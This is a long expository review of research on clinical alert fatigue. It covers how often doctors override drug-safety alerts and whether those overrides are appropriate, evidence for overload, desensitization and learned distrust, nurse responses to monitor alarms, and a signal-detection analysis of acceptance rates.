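Agreement was much lower in a Seoul emergency department, where a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged 382 alerts in light of each patient's condition. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports a kappa of 0.47 for whether the alert was right and 0.28 for whether the doctor's response was. This may be partly because kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category. The reviewers may also have disagreed more because these questions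 are harder than whether a drug pair is on a list.

Reviewers can spend minutes on a chart that the doctor had seconds to consider, and they may know what happened next. When Slight and colleagues checked whether promised monitoring took place, they used information that did not exist at the time of the override. Reviewers' expectations can also affect their judgments. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the source of the 29.4 percent figure, drew two thirds of its 300 sampled overrides from frequent overriders, and the reviewers knew that they might be looking at such doctors' work. The Leuven pharmacists may have been biased in the doctor's favor, because they read the doctor's own justification before deciding whether to object.

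The share of overrides found appropriate can depend on which ones are sampled, even when each judgment is sound. Edrees and colleagues report that 45.4 percent of overrides of high-priority interaction alerts were appropriate. They reviewed all 193 overrides for the most severe interactions and found only one appropriate. They reviewed 371 of the 15,125 others and found 68.7 percent of that sample appropriate. Weighting the two groups by their actual numbers raises the overall figure to about 68 percent. The weighted figure better estimates how often doctors were right, but the 192 inappropriate overrides of the most severe alerts barely affect it.

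### Why so many alerts are false

Most hospitals' interaction rules come from broad commercial databases. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012) argue in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* that the market has failed to fix over-inclusive lists of interactions. Some entries have little evidence behind them. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022) report in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* that about one in ten top-level interaction alerts at a hospital in Jeddah concerned clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, taken with a common type of stomach-acid drug. Studies disagree about whether the combination harms patients, and the concern applies mainly to some drugs of that type.

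*Clinical decision support systems could be modified to reduce "alert fatigue"* (2011) reports that vendors sharply limit changes to their alerts because they fear being sued if a patient is harmed after someone removes the relevant warning. Its legal analysis suggests that this fear is exaggerated and that a smaller set of warnings would not carry a high risk of litigation. But a vendor that cuts a warning still takes on any legal risk itself, while doctors get the benefit of the time saved.

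In *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (2011), Greenberg and Ridgely argue that excessive warnings may increase the malpractice risk of physicians who ignore them or turn them off. A warning that protects the vendor can therefore become evidence against a doctor who ignores it. Staff who approve alerts at Brigham and Women's told Khan and Schnipper that hospitals, like vendors, tend to favor including warnings.

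Governments add to the pressure to use alerts. Since 2016, Belgium has offered hospitals money to adopt integrated electronic records, and Van De Sijpe and colleagues write that the scheme promotes interaction alerts. Checking that a hospital has such alerts is much easier for an official than checking that they are useful.

Many other false alarms come from missing information about the patient. Leuven's software did not check the patient's QT interval before warning about drugs that lengthen it, although such warnings made up almost a third of its "very severe" alerts. At Brigham and Women's, the software warned against combining the cholesterol drug simvastatin with certain other drugs without properly accounting for the dose, even though guidelines allow some of these combinations at low doses. The Jeddah system treated the saline used to dilute an intravenous antibiotic as part of the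 drug that had caused an allergy, so other drugs mixed with saline also triggered allergy alerts.

Hospitals can remove many of these alerts by hand, but Brigham and Women's lost most of that work when it switched to the commercial system. Wong, Wright and colleagues compared three months under each system in three types of intensive care unit. Overridden alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535 after the switch, although doctors entered fewer drug orders. The share of patients with at least one overridden alert rose from 37 to 90 percent, and the override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9 to 97.0 percent.

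Some of that increase comes from how the alerts were counted. The comparison included every interaction alert in the new system but left out the least serious ones in the old system, which did not interrupt anyone. The new system also showed all its alerts together when the doctor signed the orders, so the doctor could override several at once.

### Sound filtering or a lucky habit?

Doctors may be right to override most alerts because they know things the software doesn't, such as that the first blood thinner is about to stop, that the patient has taken both drugs for years, or that a heart tracing this morning was normal. The best evidence for this comes from Leuven, where pharmacists' checks showed that doctors who dismissed blood-thinner alerts were nearly always right that the treatments did not overlap. The age alerts in Boston also suggest that doctors follow warnings when they are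 good.

On the other reading, doctors override by habit and are usually right because most alerts are wrong. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a study in which clinicians at one institution overrode every kidney-function alert. Reviewers found that only 12.5 percent of the alerts advising a different dose were right, and they judged 90.5 percent of the overrides appropriate. A clinician who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right about 87.5 percent of the time, so the result is little evidence that clinicians filtered the alerts carefully. The reviewers found five injuries, four of which followed inappropriate overrides.

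The reasons doctors give are also sometimes untrue. In Slight and colleagues' sample, doctors claimed 78 times that the patient had already tolerated the combination. In about one in five of those cases, the patient had not been taking both drugs long enough for anyone to know. Overrides of alerts for the most severe interactions are even harder to explain as filtering. The old system at Edrees and colleagues' hospital used hard stops to block these combinations. When the new system let doctors continue, they overrode 87 percent of the alerts, and reviewers found only one of those 193 overrides justified.

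Most overrides of most types of alert are probably correct, in large part because the alerts are poor. The Seoul study, which is unusual in judging both the alerts and the responses, shows that doctors can be right in most of their overrides and still dismiss many correct alerts. Only 28 of its 382 alerts were clinically right. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and reviewers found 340 of those overrides (96 percent) justified. The other 15 overrides were all of correct alerts, so doctors dismissed more than half of the 28. The numbers are small, the reviewers often disagreed, and the researchers had deliberately picked alerts that doctors often overrode. The alerts were also passive, so some doctors may never have noticed them.

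## Does repeated exposure make clinicians less responsive to alerts?

The doctors in the Seoul study dismissed more than half of the correct alerts in the sample, but data from a single point in time can't show whether alert fatigue was the reason. They might have dismissed as many on their first day with the system. Alert fatigue is a loss of responsiveness, so evidence for it has to show that clinicians respond less as they see more alerts, or more useless ones. It also has to rule out that the alerts got worse.

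### Overload, desensitization and distrust

Researchers have proposed three main ways that alerts could make clinicians less responsive: cognitive overload, desensitization, and learned distrust. In learned distrust, often called the cry-wolf effect, a doctor finds that a warning is usually false and stops acting on it.

| Mechanism | When response should fall | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
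| Cognitive overload | Many alerts arrive in the same visit or shift | Fewer alerts at once |
| Desensitization | The same alert keeps appearing for weeks or months, even if it is accurate | A break from the alert, or a new design |
| Learned distrust | Many alerts turn out to be false, even if they arrive slowly | A run of correct alerts |

Suppose a doctor gets one warning a day and every warning is correct. Only desensitization predicts that she will respond less after a year. If 19 out of 20 warnings are false, distrust also predicts a decline. Overload predicts no decline in either case, because one warning a day is easy to read.

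Redesigning alerts to look new would not help if doctors ignored them because they were wrong. But real data rarely show whether doctors ignore alerts because they have seen too many or because too many were false, since hospitals that show many alerts usually show many false ones and have done so for years.

### 1.6 million alerts in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues tested whether overload or desensitization better explains alert fatigue, using the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of community health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

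If overload is the problem, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer of the alerts they receive. The researchers had more than a million alerts, too many to check for relevance, so they instead counted repeats, which were alerts that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

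Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative changes, so a 30 percent fall would take a clinician from accepting 20 percent of reminders to 14 percent. The number of patients a clinician saw and the number of visits per year made no difference.

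The finding of no workload effect is narrow because the researchers measured workload by annual visit counts. These counts separate full-time clinicians from part-time ones, but they don't show how rushed a clinician was when a reminder appeared. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

The 30 percent figure should also be interpreted cautiously because it comes from comparing clinicians with each other. Those who received more reminders per visit may have had sicker patients and less time for routine screening. The analysis adjusted for patients' other illnesses, but only as far as billing records captured them.

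Clinicians with a lower acceptance rate may still do about as much for their patients. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20 percent of them accepts 0.6 per visit. One who gets four and accepts 14 percent accepts almost as many, 0.56 per visit.

*A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a clearer case. After a hospital system redesigned a passive alert, the alert fired 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after the redesign, so the rate of clicks per alert fell from about 60 percent to 14 percent.

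Other studies of alert volume have conflicting results. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence for overload than an acceptance rate, because reviewers judged whether the overrides were appropriate. But Ancker and colleagues also cite the 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues and a later study by Bryant and colleagues, neither of which found a link between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

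### The floor effect in drug alerts

The results for drug alerts showed the same trend as those for reminders but were much less certain. This is because clinicians accepted so few drug alerts to begin with that the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall, which statisticians call a floor effect.

For example, a clinician in this study typically received about 1,000 drug alerts a year. At an acceptance rate of 0.3 percent, the clinician would accept about three of them, and a 30 percent decline would reduce that to about two. A difference of one alert a year could easily be due to chance. Clinicians received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and the same relative decline would mean hundreds fewer accepted.

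Acceptance of drug alerts fell by about 16 percent for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeated alerts. This drop was larger than the one for reminders but was not statistically significant, so the study can't rule out fatigue with drug alerts. Clinicians may have lost their responsiveness before 2010, when the data begin, or they may never have had much.

Nurse practitioners and physicians both accepted very few drug alerts, but nurse practitioners accepted more (0.9 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for physicians). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Both groups used the same software, so the alerts alone are unlikely to explain this gap.

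### Repeats and habit

Clinicians overrode 87.9 percent of a reminder's repeats for the same patient that year if they had overridden it the first time, and 51.9 percent if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9 and 58.4 percent.

Doctors who repeatedly decline the same reminder may be acting out of habit. Wang and colleagues (2022) found that habitual tendencies were associated with dismissing alerts among physicians of every rank, and that the effect reinforced itself. But consistent judgment would look the same in the records, because a doctor who has a good reason to decline a reminder in March will usually have the same reason in June.

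Ancker and colleagues treat the lower response to repeated alerts as a sign of overload, arguing that uninformative messages use up attention. The lower response fits learned distrust at least as well, since a clinician who sees the same unhelpful message again has more reason to think it isn't worth reading.

### Does response to a new alert decline?

If clinicians become desensitized to an alert, they should respond to it most in its first months and less later. Ancker and colleagues tracked how 46 clinicians responded to six reminders that were introduced during the study and ran for at least six months. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak followed by a decline. That decline may have another cause, since more of those patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Response to two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly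 fell, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

Six reminders are a small sample, and the test covers only desensitization to a particular message. These clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year. If that had made them less responsive to reminders in general, their response to a new one would have been low from the start and stayed low.

Embi and Leonard found that physicians became less responsive to alerts over time, in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012). For 36 weeks, they followed 178 physicians who received alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, the physicians responded to about 50 percent of the alerts at first and 35 percent at the end. The rate at which they referred patients to the trial fell from about 33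 percent to 9 percent.

Sources disagree about how fast this decline is. Embi and Leonard report a fall of 2.7 percent per time period, which is two weeks according to Health Data Management and one week according to Ancker and colleagues. Two weeks fits better. A response rate of 50 percent would drop to about 30 percent after 36 weeks if it fell by 2.7 percent every two weeks, and to about 19 percent if it fell by that much every week.

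The decline could reflect desensitization or a shrinking supply of suitable patients. Doctors who referred the obvious candidates early would have had fewer left to refer later, which could explain why referrals fell faster than responses. Embi and Leonard randomly assigned physicians to receive the alerts, but this analysis included only those who received them, so it has no comparison group to help distinguish the two explanations. The response rate after eight months was 35 percent, still far higher than the rate for most drug alerts.

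### A depression alert at UCLA

An alert may also lose its effect because of the other alerts around it. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, studied a passive alert at UCLA Health, a large academic health system in California. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. The researchers counted a response if the doctor added a diagnosis, opened a link to guidance, or recorded that the patient was starting treatment, had a referral, had declined care or was already in treatment.

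The data cover 418 physicians and 55,649 office visits between September 2017 and February 2021. For more than a year, physicians responded to the depression alert at a steady 50 to 60 percent of visits. In June 2019, the average number of other reminders shown with the alert doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 per visit. The response rate then declined gradually over many months.

Murad and colleagues counted how many reminders of any kind each physician had seen in the 90 days before a visit. They then estimated how likely the physician was to respond, adjusting for physician and patient characteristics.

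| Reminders seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted chance of responding |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125–333 | 42.0% |
| 334–720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

Physicians who had recently received the most reminders had odds of responding 0.38 times those of physicians who had received the fewest. Other reminders in the same visit had a smaller effect. The chance of a response was 35.2 percent when the depression alert appeared alone and 29.7 percent when it appeared with three or more other reminders.

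The researchers conclude that alert fatigue consists of competition between alerts in the same visit and a learned effect of the alerts a physician has seen recently. Competition affected only physicians in the two middle groups of the table. Those with the fewest recent reminders may have had attention to spare, and those with the most may have already been close to their lowest response rate, ignoring the depression alert whether or not other alerts appeared with it.

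The competition effect is consistent with overload. The effect of reminders received in the previous 90 days could reflect desensitization or distrust, because the count included both useful and useless reminders. Either way, the effect seems to have spread from one alert to another. The median physician saw the depression alert only 72 times in 41 months, hardly enough to cause desensitization to that alert, yet response to it still fell as other reminders increased.

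The results barely changed when Murad and colleagues compared each physician with his or her own record at other times. This makes it less likely that they arose because physicians who never cared about reminders happened to work in clinics that showed more of them.

Reminders increased over the same months that response fell, and the model did not adjust for the date, so anything else that changed gradually could look like an effect of exposure. The decline began before the two obvious alternative explanations, a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the COVID-19 shutdown in March 2020. Doctors could also treat depression without clicking on the alert, so a missing click doesn't mean that a patient went without care.

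### Nurses and monitor alarms

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a limit. Researchers can time how long a nurse takes to respond, which measures responsiveness more directly than whether someone clicked "accept".

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in a patient's room. Reviewers judged that only 12.9 percent of alarms about a patient's condition called for action in intensive care, and 1.0 percent on a general ward.

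The researchers then studied potentially serious alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window or door, and examined whether this time varied with the number of alarms in the previous two hours that had needed no action. The table gives the response times they estimated with a statistical model.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
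|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. In the ward's raw figures, however, the median response was slightly faster after the most alarms (8.3 minutes) than after the fewest (9.8 minutes). The increase came from the slowest responses. A quarter of the alarms in the group with the most exposure went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the group with the least.

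The highest group on the ward contained only 58 alarms, and a few long absences could account for much of the pattern. If a nurse spends an hour with another patient while a loose sensor keeps setting off the monitor, the alarm count and response times both go up. The nurse may be busy rather than fatigued, or may know about the sensor. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for such differences, and they describe the study as exploratory.

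A larger follow-up did not reproduce the result. *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (Healio, 2017) reports that the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on how quickly nurses responded. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

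The follow-up does not rule out slower forms of fatigue. Fewer than one alarm in 200 needed action, so the nurses may have learned long before filming began that most alarms could wait. Another two hours of false alarms would then have changed their responses little. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster, as did nurses earlier in a shift. Desensitization over a career could explain why newer nurses responded faster, but they may also be less sure which alarms are safe to leave. Ordinary tiredness could explain the slower responses late in a shift.

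Two of the other findings suggest that nurses were judging the alarms rather than ignoring them all. Nurses responded faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and faster if they had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention. The second finding fits with learned distrust, because if false alarms reduce nurses' trust, a correct one should restore some of it.

Staff in three Swedish emergency departments also seem to have kept responding quickly to serious alarms when alarms were frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analyzed 396,011 alarms and measured how long staff took to confirm each one. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. In the urban and academic hospitals, which averaged about 120 alarms an hour, doubling that rate would be associated with a delay of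 only about one extra second for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. But staff may confirm an alarm without checking the patient.

### Laboratory experiments on the cry-wolf effect

The strongest support for learned distrust comes from psychology experiments, where researchers can control how often an alarm is right. Bonafide and colleagues cite two from 1995, by Getty and colleagues and by Bliss and colleagues, as evidence that people quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond more slowly when many are false. Ancker and colleagues cite later work by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley on how false alarms and missed events affect people's use of automated systems. They add that false alarms may also make people worse at their original task by dividing their attention.

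People in such experiments often match their response rate to the alarm's reliability, which psychologists call probability matching. If 10 percent of alarms are real, they respond to about 10 percent. This is a poor strategy unless they can tell which alarms are real. Someone who responds at random to 10 of 100 alarms will, on average, catch one of the 10 real ones and miss nine. Someone who could identify every real alarm would also respond to 10, so the response rate alone doesn't show whether people can tell which alarms are real.

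In the Seoul study, doctors accepted 27 of 382 alerts, and 28 of the 382 were correct. Of the 27 alerts they accepted, 13 were correct, compared with about two if they had chosen at random. The doctors missed 15 correct alerts, but they were clearly using information about the drugs or the patient, rather than just accepting alerts at the rate that alerts were correct (probability matching).

The experiments may not apply as well to prescribing, partly because a prescribing alert names the drugs and the danger, while a simple alarm tells the listener little except that it went off. A doctor can often judge from the alert's title alone whether it matters for this patient. The experiments probably apply better to bedside monitors, where a nurse down the hall may know only that an alarm has sounded. In the hospital that Bonafide and colleagues studied, the text message to the nurse's phone gave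 the room number and the word "monitor".

Doctors also get much less feedback when prescribing. A doctor who overrides an interaction alert may never see the patient again, and most patients who take a risky combination come to no harm. Overriding a correct warning therefore usually feels the same as overriding a false one. Doctors could learn to distrust an accurate alert because the injury rarely happens.

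In a simulation closer to actual prescribing, van der Sijs and colleagues had clinicians handle drug alerts under time pressure. Ancker and colleagues report that some of the errors appeared to be automatic actions, made without conscious thought. How often this happened is unclear, because they give the figure as both 8 of 211 alerts (about 4 percent) and 13 percent. Even if the errors were automatic, establishing that clinicians had become less responsive would require observing the same clinicians before they had seen many alerts.

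### Doctors who ignore alerts without feeling fatigued

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues asked 20 junior doctors in Australia about their experience of alert fatigue. Their answers show signs of all three mechanisms. Some described losing track when up to ten alerts appeared at once. One doctor said that after an alert had popped up 20 times in a day, people stopped paying attention to it, whatever its color or font. Others compared repetitive alerts to the boy who cried wolf or said that irrelevant alerts had made them suspicious of alerts in general.

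Some doctors, however, reported less fatigue from the alerts they found least useful. One said of the hospital's alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Many also felt no fatigue when they recognized an alert by its title or layout and dismissed it. Only alerts that took effort to interpret were consistently tiring. Newton and colleagues suggest that rapid overriding may protect doctors from burnout by sparing them that effort.

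Clinicians can therefore feel fatigued without becoming less responsive, or become less responsive without feeling fatigued. A doctor who reads every warning may end the day exhausted, while one who has stopped paying attention to them may feel fine. Newton and colleagues recommend adding clinicians' own reports to the usual measures. These reports would show how burdensome clinicians find alerts, but they could miss those who have disengaged the most.

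The interviews also suggest that doctors can learn from colleagues to ignore alerts, regardless of their own exposure. New doctors watched colleagues click through alerts and asked them how to respond. One said that seeing others complain and skip past alerts set the tone. A doctor could start ignoring alerts within days of arriving on a ward, well before overload or boredom had time to develop. A study that measured fatigue as a decline in responsiveness would then find little or none.

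Making a mistake sometimes broke the habit, but one doctor said complacency returned after a while without another mistake. These are the recollections of 20 volunteers, so they can't show how common these experiences are.

### How could anyone measure alert fatigue?

Researchers don't agree on what alert fatigue is. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, define it as reduced responsiveness but also include high override rates in the definition, so any system with poor alerts would seem to have fatigued users. Gani, Litchfield and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, describe it as "a chronic negligence", which assumes clinicians are at fault.

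Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one working measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. This measures a suspected cause of fatigue rather than the clinician's response. Twelve of the reviews reported alert numbers and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that overrides concentrated in one type of alert may not reflect fatigue. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides among the types with data, but not the highest override rate. Fatigued doctors would probably override every type at a similar rate. The doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions in particular, perhaps because the alerts explained it badly. If so, removing other alerts would do little to help.

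They propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall from baseline in the share of responses that are appropriate. Reviewers at a hospital would first judge a sample of responses, counting both correct acceptances and correct overrides as appropriate, so a rise in correct overrides would not count as fatigue. The hospital would repeat the review over the following months and adjust for other influences, such as seasonal workload. If 85 percent of responses were appropriate at the start and the rate dropped to 70 percent and stayed there, that would suggest fatigue.

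Ray and colleagues call the proposal hypothetical, and nobody appears to have tested it. To validate it, researchers would need to check whether appropriate responses fall when alerts become more numerous or less relevant, and whether clinicians show signs of overload, desensitization or distrust at the same time. The UCLA study has the stable baseline and the long decline, but its researchers did not judge whether each response was appropriate. That would require reading patients' charts repeatedly, and reviewers often disagree.

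Another difficulty is getting a baseline from before fatigue sets in. Ray and colleagues assume that fatigue builds up over time, but most hospitals have shown alerts for years, so their clinicians may already be fatigued when measurement starts. A hospital that switches on hundreds of alerts at once might overload its doctors in the first week and never record a baseline without fatigue.

The measure could also miss severe fatigue when most alerts are false, because a doctor who dismisses everything unread is still usually right. If 10 of every 100 alerts are correct, a doctor who goes from handling them all properly to dismissing them all unread sees her appropriate response rate fall only from 100 to 90 percent, while her response rate to the correct alerts falls from 100 percent to zero. If the share of correct alerts then drops to 2 in 100, her appropriate response rate rises to 98 percent,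 although she still reads none of them.

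## Do clinicians still act on the alerts that are right?

An override rate combines how often clinicians accept correct alerts with how often they accept false ones. A hospital wants the first rate to be high and the second to be low. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell real signals from false ones, offers a way to separate these two rates.

Let H (for "hit") be the chance that a clinician accepts a correct alert, and F (for "false alarm") the chance that the clinician accepts a false one. Then:

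override rate = 1 − [PPV × H + (1 − PPV) × F]

PPV × H is the share of all alerts that are correct and accepted, (1 − PPV) × F is the share that are false and accepted, and clinicians override the rest.

### Two doctors with almost the same override rate

The software in the earlier worked example had a PPV of 8.3 percent, so of every 1,000 alerts, 83 are correct and 917 are false. An attentive doctor accepts 90 percent of the correct alerts (H = 0.90) and 2 percent of the false ones (F = 0.02). She therefore accepts 9.3 percent of all alerts (0.083 × 0.90 + 0.917 × 0.02 = 0.093) and overrides 90.7 percent. A colleague who accepts one alert in ten at random, without reading any, has an H and an F of 0.10 and overrides 90.0 percent.

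The attentive doctor has a slightly higher override rate than her colleague, even though she misses 8 correct alerts and her colleague misses 75. H has little effect on the override rate because so few alerts are correct. If the attentive doctor's H fell by half, to 0.45, her override rate would rise by less than four percentage points, to 94.4 percent.

### A stricter criterion or weaker discrimination

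A clinician's H can fall because they need more concern before they accept an alert, or because they have become worse at telling correct alerts from false ones. Signal detection theory assumes that each alert leaves the clinician with some level of concern about the patient. Correct alerts cause more concern on average, but some false alerts cause more concern than some correct ones. The clinician accepts an alert when their concern passes a cut-off, which psychologists call the criterion. Discrimination is the difference between the average concern caused by correct alerts and by false ones.

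If concern follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of alert, H and F are enough to calculate discrimination. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. The attentive doctor has a d′ of about 3.3, and the colleague who answers at random has a d′ of 0.

The table also shows two other doctors. One can tell the two kinds of alert apart as well as the attentive doctor can, but she has to be more concerned before she will change an order. The other has become worse at telling them apart.

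| Doctor | Correct alerts accepted (of 83) | False alerts accepted (of 917) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 75 | 18 | 90.7% |
| Stricter criterion, same discrimination | 50 | 1 | 94.9% |
| Weaker discrimination | 50 | 43 | 90.7% |
| Random | 8 | 92 | 90.0% |

The strict doctor and the doctor who is worse at telling correct alerts from incorrect ones miss the same number of correct alerts. Only the strict doctor's override rate goes up, so a hospital that monitored override rates would notice only her.

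A strict criterion can be reasonable. At a PPV of 8.3 percent, false alerts outnumber correct ones by 11 to 1, so a doctor who considered both kinds of mistake equally bad should demand strong evidence before changing an order. If missing a correct alert were 11 times as bad as accepting a false one, that would offset the larger number of false alerts and remove this reason for a strict criterion. Weaker discrimination can't be justified this way, because a doctor who stops reading alerts can't tell correct ones from false ones, whatever share of them she accepts.

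Psychologists can measure discrimination and criterion in experiments because they know the right answers. For example, *The message matters* calculated the two separately for people who searched for cancers with the help of computer prompts. In a hospital, someone first has to decide which alerts were right.

### Estimates from patients' charts

The Seoul emergency department study by Park and colleagues allows a rough estimate of H and F. Doctors accepted 13 of the 28 correct alerts, so H was 46 percent. They accepted between 8 and 14 of the 354 false ones, depending on how one counts six responses that the reviewers could not classify, so F was 2 to 4 percent. These figures give a d′ of 1.7 to 1.9, far better than random but well below the attentive doctor's. Because there were only 28 correct alerts, any H from about 30 to 64 percent would fit the data.

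From the hospital's electronic log alone, the doctors would have seemed to respond almost the same way to correct and false alerts. Reviewers judged 7.0 percent of the 200 sampled alerts logged as overridden to be correct, compared with 7.7 percent of the 182 logged as accepted. But in about 155 of the 182 "accepted" cases, the doctor ordered the same drug for the patient again within 48 hours. The difference in response to correct and false alerts appeared only after the researchers counted these cases as overrides. Because they deliberately sampled so many "accepted" alerts, the estimates of H and F may not hold for the whole department.

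The Massachusetts study by Edrees and colleagues suggests a much lower H. Doctors overrode 87 percent of alerts for the most severe drug interactions, and reviewers found only one of the 193 overrides appropriate. Doctors therefore received about 222 alerts and accepted about 29. If all the accepted alerts were correct, H was about 13 percent. But this estimate depends on the reviewers' view that doctors should almost never combine these drugs. If some of the combinations were acceptable for the patients involved, H was higher.

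### Eighteen residents in a simulation

Studies with invented patients avoid some of these problems because researchers can decide the right response in advance. Van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, observed 18 hospital residents entering orders for made-up cases. Van der Sijs's doctoral thesis gives the details. The residents worked at a teaching hospital in Rotterdam and used the test version of its prescribing software in a noisy room, under time pressure and with a pager going off. They thought the study was about how easy the software was to use. The researchers designed the orders to set off 13 alerts. The right response was to change the order for 6 of them and to override the other 7, sometimes with extra monitoring or another drug. Afterward, the researchers asked the residents to explain their responses.

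Residents handled 63 of 211 alerts (30 percent) incorrectly, because their action, their reason or both were wrong. They took the correct action, whatever their reason, on 58 of the 96 alerts that called for a changed order, so H was about 60 percent. They handled 13 of the 115 alerts that called for an override incorrectly, so F was at most 11 percent. F was probably lower, because some of those 13 mistakes were overrides without the necessary precautions.

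Even 60 percent may be an overestimate. One of the six alerts concerned a thousandfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin, written in milligrams instead of micrograms. All 18 residents handled it correctly, but 15 corrected the dose before any alert appeared. Excluding that alert, the figure falls to 40 of 78, or 51 percent. Surgical residents also did the right thing for the wrong reason in 13 percent of cases, and internal medicine residents did so in 5 percent.

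Only 8 of the 63 errors (13 percent of the errors and about 4 percent of the alerts) seemed to involve no conscious thought. Three of those occurred when two warnings appeared in succession in the same window and the resident never noticed the second. In 40 cases, the resident applied a rule that was wrong or did not fit the patient, and in 15 the resident tried to reason through an unfamiliar problem and failed. The researchers acknowledge that some residents may have acted automatically and made up a reason afterward.

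The most common mistake concerned captopril, a blood pressure drug. If a patient who already takes a diuretic starts captopril at the usual dose, blood pressure can drop severely. The hospital's software gave the same warning whichever drug the patient started first, so doctors could usually ignore it safely. In the simulation, the patient was already taking a diuretic and needed a lower dose of captopril, but 15 of the 18 residents handled the alert incorrectly. Many knew about the interaction but said the two drugs were a standard combination, or that they could simply monitor the patient's blood pressure.

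This is fairly good evidence that a history of useless warnings can lead doctors to dismiss a useful one. But the study had no comparison group of residents who had never seen the alert, so ignorance of why the sequence matters could also explain the result.

Five residents made remarks that the researchers judged to be signs of alert fatigue, for example that they simply skipped interaction alerts. The sample was small and self-selected. Of the 90 residents invited, 19 took part, and the researchers excluded one of them.

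### A change of software at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Estimates of H at one point in time don't show whether more alerts would lower it. A natural experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston gives better evidence. On May 31, 2015, the hospital's clinics replaced their own record system with Epic's. Researchers compared drug interaction alerts shown to 3,277 clinicians in the six months before and after the switch. They counted an alert as accepted if the doctor canceled the new drug or stopped the old one.

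A commercial list of interactions replaced the one the hospital had refined over two decades. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 drug orders, and drug alerts of all kinds rose from about 9 to 36. Clinicians had accepted 30.7 percent of interruptive interaction alerts before the change and accepted 6.2 percent after it.

For the most severe interactions, acceptance fell from 100 to 8.4 percent, but the old system's hard stops gave doctors no choice, so the 100 percent doesn't measure how attentive they were. The fall in the middle tier, from 29.3 to 7.5 percent, is more informative because doctors could override those alerts in both systems.

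Some of that fall could have come from less useful alerts on the new list, so the researchers compared alert acceptance for the same drug pairs before and after the switch.

| Drug pair | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram and omeprazole | 29.6% | 8.9% |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | 20.6% | 5.8% |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | 31.7% | 17.9% |

These warnings concerned the same drugs at the same hospital, so a longer list of trivial interactions can't be the whole explanation. Doctors had become less likely to act on a given warning.

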